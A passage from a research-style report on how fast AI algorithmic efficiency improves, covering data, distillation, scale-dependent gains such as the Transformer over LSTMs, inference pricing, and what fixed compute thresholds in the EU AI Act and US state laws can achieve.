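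The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. But companies publish very little about how much computation post-training takes. If a researcher counts the higher score but misses some of the computation behind it, the method looks more efficient than it is. Reasoning models also use more computation to answer each question, which training compute doesn't include.

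Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can have an even larger effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT and took only 3% as much computation to train. Comparing only these two training runs gives a saving of more than thirtyfold. However, DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues removed distilled models from their data.

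Some of the measured progress may also be specific to the tests. Developers can train on material that closely resembles a benchmark, which raises the score more than it raises usefulness in ordinary work. Anson Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

### Better data

All these estimates count better training data as a better method. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of the improvement. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that far outperforms Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. He describes the two models' architecture and training setup as practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice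 questions designed to teach the skills that benchmarks test.

Millidge also points to AI companies' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from the large AI companies. He admits he has no detailed evidence for his overall claim, and suggests testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation.

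In September 2026, researchers published a small version of this test. They combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer designs helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The combined improvement was only about 1.57-fold a year.

That result supports Millidge on the relative importance of data, at least for small models. The largest runs used a millionth of the compute set as the European threshold, and large models may benefit less from careful filtering because they have more room to store low-quality material without harm. Some new designs may also show their advantage only in larger runs. But the test left out artificial data and expert-written examples, which Millidge emphasises, so data could also matter more than the results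 suggest.

Anson Ho accepts that data is probably responsible for much of the progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the differences in design seem far too small to explain that. He also notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. But he isn't sure data can explain such fast progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found it.

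The source of the data matters as well as its quality. If a developer publishes a better way to filter web pages, others can use it without having a strong model. But before anyone can use data written by a strong model, someone must train that model. Suppose one company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, and a second company uses that model's answers to train a nearly equal one with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Catching up now takes about 33 times less compute, but no one has found a way to reach that ability for the first time with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Rules that count only the second company's training run would miss most of the compute its model depends on.

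### Training compute and price

The price of using AI has also fallen very quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts this fall at roughly 725-fold, which is more than 80-fold a year and much faster than the average.

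These figures measure the cost of running a finished model, which can fall even when training takes more computation. The 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to train on 200 billion tokens. A developer might get similar performance from a model half that size by training it on a trillion tokens. Training would take 3 × 10²² FLOP, two and a half times as much, but each word of an answer would need about half the computation. Companies with millions of users have good reason to train models this way.

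Prices also depend on factors unrelated to a model's ability or training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes engineering improvements that lower costs by making better use of particular chips, without changing the number of FLOP. Competition can also lower prices. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38% since the start of August, and that Chinese companies were in a price war. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* explains that such price cuts end once companies have given up their extra profit, while technical progress can continue.

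Other price estimates vary with the test and the period. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found falls of 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. To isolate the contribution of better methods, they looked at open models, which sell for close to cost because any company can run them, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That left a fall of about threefold a year. This happens to match the 2024 estimate for pretraining, but it describes the cost of answering a question, so a regulator could not use it to work out how much compute the next model will take to train.

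## Why a better method can be worth more on larger computers

Some new methods save a far larger proportion of compute in large training runs than in small ones. Most estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling assume that the proportion is the same at every size. The measured fall would therefore have been smaller if developers had not moved to larger training runs.

### Shifting the curve and changing its slope

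In Amodei's illustration, the new method halves the cost of reaching any given score, which shifts the scaling curve sideways without changing its shape. This improvement is scale-independent. A scale-dependent improvement also changes the curve's slope, so its compute-equivalent gain depends on how much compute the developer uses.

The scaling law shows by how much. Leave out the error E that no model could remove, and suppose that the rest of the loss is a C^(−α) with the old method and b C^(−β) with the new one, where C is training compute. The exponents α and β determine how fast the loss falls as compute grows, while a and b set its overall level. If the old method uses C FLOP, the new one reaches the same loss with a different amount, C′:

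b C′^(−β) = a C^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain as a function of the old method's compute:

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute.

Take α = 0.06 and β = 0.09. The exponent 1 − α/β is then one third, so a thousandfold increase in the old method's compute multiplies the gain by ten. Suppose the two methods perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP:

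| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Compute with the new method for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10¹³ | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 10 |
| 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ | 100 |

The new method is ten times worse in the first row. A researcher limited to runs of that size would probably abandon it.

The gain also depends on which method's compute we start from. Measured against the new method's compute, C′, it grows as C′^(β/α − 1), which here is the square root of C′, so a thousandfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by about 32. A developer who spends 10¹⁸ FLOP on the new method gets a model that the old method could match only with about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a gain of about 32. The table gives a gain of 10 at 10¹⁸ FLOP because it measures from the old method's compute. "The gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which method uses that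 amount.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual methods behind the 22,000-fold total gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies for language models. They started with ablation experiments on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. In each experiment, they replaced one modern part with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

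Most of the gains were small. A newer way of encoding each word's position made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) made it 1.17 times as efficient. Switching between common learning-rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%. A better arrangement of the steps that keep signals inside the network at a steady size had a larger effect, making training about 1.87 times as efficient.

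These gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate effects of four components gives an expected gain of about 3.5-fold, but replacing all four at once changed efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Testing one old part in an otherwise new system exaggerates how much its replacement contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T.

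They then compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, a recurrent network widely used for language before 2017. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Published estimates for improvements they did not test, including a factor of 3 for better datasets, bring the total gain to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their proposed explanation is that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. They trained both at a range of sizes and found a scaling exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. As compute rose, the gain from using the Transformer went from 7.9-fold to 29-fold and then to about 77-fold. A Transformer built from 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one, so later refinements mostly shifted the curve without making it steeper. Extending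 the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 budget, gives a 352-fold gain.

The only other strongly scale-dependent improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found was a change in how compute is divided between a larger model and more data, not a new network design. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that recommended about 155 times as many parameters but only 6.5 times as much data for a thousandfold increase in compute. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained a model called Chinchilla using a more even division. In the version of their formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, the same increase calls for about 23 times as many parameters and 44 times as much data.

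At 10²⁰ FLOP the two rules give nearly the same loss. Beyond that, the old rule produces models that are increasingly too large for their data, so the gain from correcting it grows. The gain is 3.7-fold at the 2023 budget, and the formula gives about 9-fold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Multiplying the 352-fold and 3.7-fold gains by the 2.6-fold gain from all the scale-independent improvements gives a total of about 3,360-fold, down from 6,930-fold in an earlier version of the paper. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divide the credit using logarithms, so that two successive tenfold gains count equally. By that measure, 88% of the progress is scale-dependent, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small innovations might make up the difference, or the fitted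 exponents might be slightly wrong.

Developers who kept training small models gained much less from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, these methods might have brought only a 20-fold improvement in a decade, less than the 32-fold they attribute to ten years of Moore's law.

### Why the baseline matters

If an old method falls further behind as compute grows, a company can appear to make steady progress without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods but exponentially more compute each year. They assume that these models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary Transformers.

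Effective compute has the same problem because it measures every model against a fixed older method. In this example, a forecaster who used LSTMs as the baseline would see methods improve rapidly. That improvement would stop immediately if companies stopped building larger computers, but the forecaster might expect it to continue.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, shows how large the difference could be, using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper that are higher than the current ones. Efficiency improves 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months, if compute follows the growth in training budgets from 2017 to 2025, but only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, if compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the smaller gain comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, so a developer who had already made that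 change would have seen far slower progress at fixed compute.

### How much the extrapolation can support

The largest Transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Training it on 40 tokens per parameter, as Gundlach and colleagues did, took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 352-fold gain is a projection to the 2023 budget, which is about 65,000 times larger.

Small errors in the slopes become large over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent improvements accounted for most of the gain across this range, but the test assumed there was a gap, so it cannot show whether the gap is real.

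The main doubt is whether better tuning of the LSTMs would narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted the learning rate separately for each kind of network and confirmed that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version. But they took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study, including one that limited it to learning from connections over 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use 128. They also cite a similar case, in which researchers long thought that SGD, an older training algorithm, was much worse for Transformers than its successor Adam, until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap.

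Earlier research gives mixed support. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. A 2022 study of translation compared several designs, including a Transformer-LSTM hybrid, and found that they benefited about equally from more data. The cause of the steeper curve is also unsettled. The Transformer's better use of parallel chips explains why it trains in less time, but not why its loss falls faster for each additional FLOP.

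The loss may not follow a single power law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits Transformer results with a curve whose exponent falls from about 0.115 at small scale to 0.032 at large scale. If the exponents for LSTMs and Transformers change at different scales, the gap between large models could be much larger or smaller than the gap measured between tiny ones.

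Projections of this kind sometimes hold. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a better scaling exponent for a method that enlarges the model during training. The researchers fitted a curve to small runs, then trained a model that grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters, using 8 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. The result was slightly better than predicted. This is good evidence that a new method can change the slope, though extrapolating 8-fold is a far easier test than extrapolating 65,000-fold.

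The experiments also leave out better data and reinforcement learning, two important sources of recent progress. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on checkable problems is probably scale-dependent, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes, and small models stop improving sooner. But nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale. Data improvements could instead be worth less at larger scales. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which filtering the training data helped small runs but became harmful with enough compute.

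The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly good, but the 352-fold figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The 88% share describes the methods that Gundlach and colleagues examined, up to 2023, and could be quite different for later progress.

### A second classification of methods

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had already divided methods in a similar way in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at large scale. They used published results to sort well-known methods into these two groups, and tested some of the methods on small versions of GPT-2.

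Three compute-independent methods together improved efficiency about 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes the test models as having about 165 million parameters. Josephson, one of the researchers, estimates from the literature that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

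That estimate agrees with Gundlach and colleagues about which kind of method matters most, but it is weaker evidence because the classification relies mainly on published results and mixes several reasons for preferring a method on large machines. Sanderson and colleagues count multi-query attention as compute-dependent because it saves memory, which matters more in large models, yet they measured no gain in training (a factor of 1). FlashAttention, one of the three methods behind the 3.5-fold figure, makes chips work faster without reducing the number of operations.

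Their estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer is also weak evidence about how the gain changes with scale. It comes from dividing the training compute of older translation systems by that of the 2017 Transformers. The lower figure is from English–German translation and the higher one from English–French, so the difference between them doesn't show that the gain grows with compute. The older systems also combined several models, which makes the Transformer's advantage look larger.

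Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, argues that researchers can discover scale-dependent methods without large computers, by running small experiments and extrapolating. He points out that progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments now come close to the size of the largest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. Gundlach's experiments partly support Davidson, since three days on eight older V100 chips were enough to show the difference in slopes, but the researchers already knew which two designs to compare.

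### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. More recent research suggests the gain is larger and grows with scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small sub-networks called experts replace part of each layer, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. DeepSeekMoE, for example, has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion for each token, and performs about as well as an ordinary model with 7 billion.

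An early study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), found that the benefit of experts shrinks as models grow, though experts should still help up to at least 900 billion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) attribute this decline to the earlier study's design. It trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which was too little data for the largest ones, and kept the experts at a fixed size.

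Krajewski and colleagues varied both model size and the amount of training data in more than 100 experiments. Their mixture-of-experts models needed longer training to become competitive, but then gained more from additional data. According to their fitted curves, such a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches an ordinary Transformer trained with 20 times as much computation, and this multiple exceeds 40 above 10²⁵ FLOP. The 40-fold figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 3.7 billion parameters.

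Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group found a smaller gain that also grows with compute (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025). They trained more than 300 models and predicted a gain of over 7-fold at 10²² FLOP for a mixture-of-experts design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. They then trained a model of this design with 17.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 0.85 billion for each token, and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. This confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but the claim that it keeps growing still depends on the fitted curve.

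In both studies, the gain from mixture-of-experts grows much more slowly with compute than the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. The gain that Krajewski and colleagues report doubles as compute rises 100,000-fold, which means it grows by about 15% for every tenfold increase. The formula from Tian and colleagues gives roughly 25%. With Gundlach's exponents, the Transformer's gain is multiplied by about 2.4 for the same increase. Most of the benefit of mixture-of-experts is therefore already present at moderate scale, and very large runs add to it gradually.

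Some of the increase may also come from how researchers count computation. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives scaling laws from theory and identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant, not the exponent. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that if researchers count only the model's FLOP, the best design is always the one that uses the smallest share of its experts in the range tested. Running the model on a real cluster favors a larger share, because every expert takes up memory even when idle and chips have to exchange data to send tokens to the right experts.

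Replacing Gundlach and colleagues' twofold gain with a sevenfold one would raise their total from 3,360-fold to nearly 12,000-fold. Also counting the sevenfold gain as scale-dependent would raise the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%. However, the designs with many small experts came into wide use only after 2023, so this calculation better describes what developers can do now than the period Gundlach and colleagues studied.

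### Dividing the credit between methods and compute

When a new method changes the slope, there is no unique way to divide past progress between methods and compute. In the example with exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, suppose a developer starts with the old method at 10¹⁵ FLOP and ends with the new one at 10¹⁸. The old method would need about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the final model, so effective compute has grown by a factor of about 32,000.

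If the developer increases compute first, the increase contributes a 1,000-fold gain and the later change of method contributes 32-fold. If the developer changes the method first, the change contributes nothing, because the two methods are equally good at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the increase in compute accounts for the whole 32,000-fold gain. The starting point and the final model are the same either way. The order would make no difference if the improvement were scale-independent.

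Estimates of how much progress came from more computation therefore depend on the assumption that a better method gives the same gain at every scale of computation. Ho and colleagues, for example, attribute 60–95% of the improvement in language models to more computation. Much of what they attribute to better methods may be the Transformer's growing advantage, which developers could get only by increasing compute. Without the Transformer, much of the compute behind the rest of the improvement might not have been worth buying.

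*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a deliberately extreme model. Forecasters usually calculate ability as the efficiency of the methods, A, multiplied by training compute, T. The model replaces A with the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 increases ability from 10 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing. If T then doubles to 20 and A is already at least 20, ability rises to 400. In this model, better methods eventually stop helping unless compute grows too, and some may show their full benefit only on larger computers.

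They also offer another explanation for Gundlach's results. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies were building larger computers and paying for ways to use them. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that needed computers nobody had, and could not have tested them. If compute stopped growing, they might work harder on getting better results from small runs, as some university laboratories already do. Progress at fixed compute could then be faster than the record from 2012 to 2023 suggests, because few leading developers had a reason to pursue it in those years.

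## What legal compute thresholds can still tell a regulator

In December 2026, the European Union and three American states had laws that single out AI models by training compute. Each law sets its threshold at a fixed number of operations, while developers keep buying more computation and getting more capability from each operation.

| Law or bill | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
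|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Amended in March 2026, takes effect in 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit of large companies | Signed in July 2026 |
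| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | Would make the state rules federal | Discussion draft from June 2026 |

### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or foreseeing that it will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the other duties, which include adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and protection against theft. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

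A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such risk. A model below the threshold is not presumed to be free of systemic risk, and the Commission can still designate it as posing one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes both routes.

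The American states set the threshold ten times higher and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the policy group Center Forward (2026), California's law requires developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models too, and applied only above a compute cost of $100 million. Legislators removed both provisions in March 2026 and adopted California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The New York law takes effect in 2027, according to Fox News.

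Illinois went further by requiring an independent auditor to check large developers' compliance every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as a first for any state. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the audits in 2028. It also gives every frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and defines the catastrophic risks that large developers must assess, such as a model helping to cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

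These are mostly duties to disclose and report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Congress has not passed an equivalent. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes as an attempt to make the three-state regime federal. Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) could become the first comprehensive federal framework, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. It would set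 no binding federal safety standards and would leave stronger state laws in place.

Lawmakers also differ on what counts as training. Researchers usually count only the final pretraining run. Illinois adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including when a developer applies them to an existing model. The EU counts everything meant to improve a model before its release, even the computation for generating synthetic data. Including synthetic data partly accounts for distillation, but it still leaves out the training of the model that generates the data. Regulators also have to rely on the companies' own figures, which the EU has no independent way to check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the technical options.

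### Whether the EU has updated its number

The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation, and lists more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

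The European Commission put the threshold review among its 2026 priorities in an internal list from February, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in September, when Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the thresholds in force. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, it fell more than tenfold while the Commission considered a change.

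### More models cross the threshold every year

The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. No model on the market had used that much compute when the order appeared. The Center for Data Innovation says Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass the threshold, and cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

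Cheaper hardware contributes to this. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, Heim and Koessler's $70 million run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $35 million in 2026 and will cost less than $9 million in 2030. Many companies that aren't considered frontier developers could afford that.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that such companies would have to pay for audits and risk frameworks although their models pose no catastrophic risk. It is not obvious that the models pose no such risk. Developers will have better methods by 2030, so a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that year may be far more capable than Grok 3 even if it is ordinary for its time. If Grok 3 was capable enough to deserve scrutiny, so are the 200 later models. The threshold covers too many models only if it is meant to single out the few most advanced developers, or if experience has shown by then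 that abilities at Grok 3's level do little harm.

### Dangerous abilities can become cheap enough to escape

The opposite failure concerns a particular ability, such as giving a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. Suppose that training a model with this ability takes R FLOP today, and that better methods divide this amount by g every year. After t years, a developer needs R/gᵗ. The ability falls to the threshold T when

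R/gᵗ = T, or t = ln(R/T)/ln(g)

With the range of rates that researchers have estimated, this gives:

| Compute needed today | Years to reach the threshold at 3-fold a year | At 10-fold | At 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 times the threshold | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 times the threshold | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The middle row compares an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Setting the threshold ten times lower delays the point at which the ability falls below it by only 2.1 years at the slowest of these rates and about seven months at the fastest.

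The right rate depends on who is trying to catch up. Some model already has the ability, so the fast estimates for catch-up progress seem to apply, though a developer who can't train on a stronger model's outputs will probably take longer. If Whitfill's correction to the historical estimate is right, the compute needed for the ability falls only about 1.13-fold a year. It would then take about 19 years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a fixed threshold would work quite well.

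The formula also assumes that new methods help equally at every scale. Suppose instead that each year's methods give a tenfold gain at 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the gain halves with each tenfold reduction in compute. (Gundlach's exponents for LSTMs and Transformers imply that the gain shrinks by about this much.) In the first year, the compute needed for the ability falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. In the second year it falls only fivefold, to 2 × 10²⁴, and after three years it is about 6.5 × 10²³, compared with 10²³ if the gain had stayed tenfold. When gains depend on scale in this way, the compute needed for an ability falls more slowly once it is already low. The companies with the largest runs also gain the most, which makes training compute a better guide to which companies are at the frontier.

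### The case for a first filter

Like Heim and Koessler, Pistillo and colleagues treat a compute threshold as a filter for models that need closer scrutiny. In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, they accept that a fixed number is a poor measure of danger and want lawmakers to include a way to update it.

Pistillo and colleagues base their argument on the scaling curve, which shows ability rising with compute, sometimes in abrupt jumps. GPT-3's developers found that small versions could hardly do arithmetic, and that performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the tests give no credit for nearly correct answers. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often what matters. For example, people care whether a self-driving car crashes, and a near miss counts as a success.

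If abilities can appear suddenly, developers are most likely to encounter new ones in the largest training runs. A regulator can't write a test for an unknown ability, but it can require developers to look for one. To do this, it needs a criterion it can apply before the model exists, and training compute provides one. A high compute threshold also exempts most universities and small companies, because they can't afford very large runs.

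On this view, the times in the table are how long governments and security teams have to build defences after a dangerous ability first appears in a model the law covers, before models below the threshold can have it too. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, an ability that first appears at ten times the threshold leaves them one year. The state laws require developers to disclose risks, but someone still has to use that time to patch software and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

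### Hooker's and Ball's objections

According to Ansari's *Beyond Training*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker rejects the link between training compute and risk. She argues that the relationship is unstable and that risk does not always rise with compute. She also argues that thresholds ignore techniques that improve a model after training. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b illustrate the first point, since they used equal training compute but have very different scores.

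That is a strong objection to using the same number for many years. It is weaker against a filter, which only requires that the largest runs of a given year include the models with new abilities. This can still be true when a small model from 2025 beats a large one from 2020, but not when a model well below the threshold has an ability that no larger model has shown. The Transformer came close to being such a model in 2017, when it beat translation systems trained with several times more computation.

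In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, policy analyst Dean Ball objects to compute thresholds on economic grounds. He compares them with American banking law, which regulates banks more strictly as they get larger. Banks generally want to grow, so the strictest rules reach the most successful ones. But AI companies want to use less computation even without regulation, because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason. Ball cites a model from the Canadian company Cohere that, a year after the original GPT-4, outperformed it with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

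A developer whose planned training run is slightly above a legal threshold can use a more efficient method to get under it. For example, a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with a method only 1.2 times as efficient, and Amodei says companies regularly find improvements of that size. He also reports that companies spend their savings on further training, so frontier developers seem less likely to use efficiency gains to stay under the threshold. A company that wants the best model in the world has little to gain from staying below 10²⁵ FLOP if its rivals are using far more.

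Ball also argues that regulators have no good way to maintain the threshold. If they keep raising it to match the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which he says already test their models seriously, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities without oversight. If they leave it unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry. He prefers voluntary testing standards and amendments to existing law, but he would still allow reporting requirements at frontier levels of compute. His disagreement with Heim and Koessler is therefore partly about which duties a threshold should trigger. Reporting a large run takes little effort, so a crude filter is good enough for that purpose, but a strict licensing rule would need a much better measure of danger.

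### Computation after training

Hooker's second point, about what happens after training, is a harder problem for using thresholds as a filter. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Both methods use inference compute, the computation needed to run a finished model. Ansari finds that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and Britain's voluntary approach do not count it.

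In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers directly might take only 10²⁴ when it samples many answers or reasons at length. The total computation then depends on how often people use the ability. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, takes about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Running it takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a thousand attempts at a question, of 10,000 tokens each, take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One A100 could do that in under two hours at its rated speed. Answering a million questions this way would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as training the model.

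A company with millions of customers would therefore usually prefer to train a better model. But someone who needs only one answer, such as an exploitable flaw in a particular program, can pay for the thousand attempts. The method works best when a computer can check which attempt succeeded, as it often can with software.

Regulators can't fix this by adding inference to the training total. Answering a popular model's users can take several orders of magnitude more computation than training it, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, so the sum would measure popularity more than ability. A limit on the computation for each answer would track ability better, but users can get around it by sending the same question many times.

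Cloud companies could instead check who is running large workloads. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and found that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. None was adequate against a well-resourced state running a model itself, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove the controls built into it.

### Revising the number

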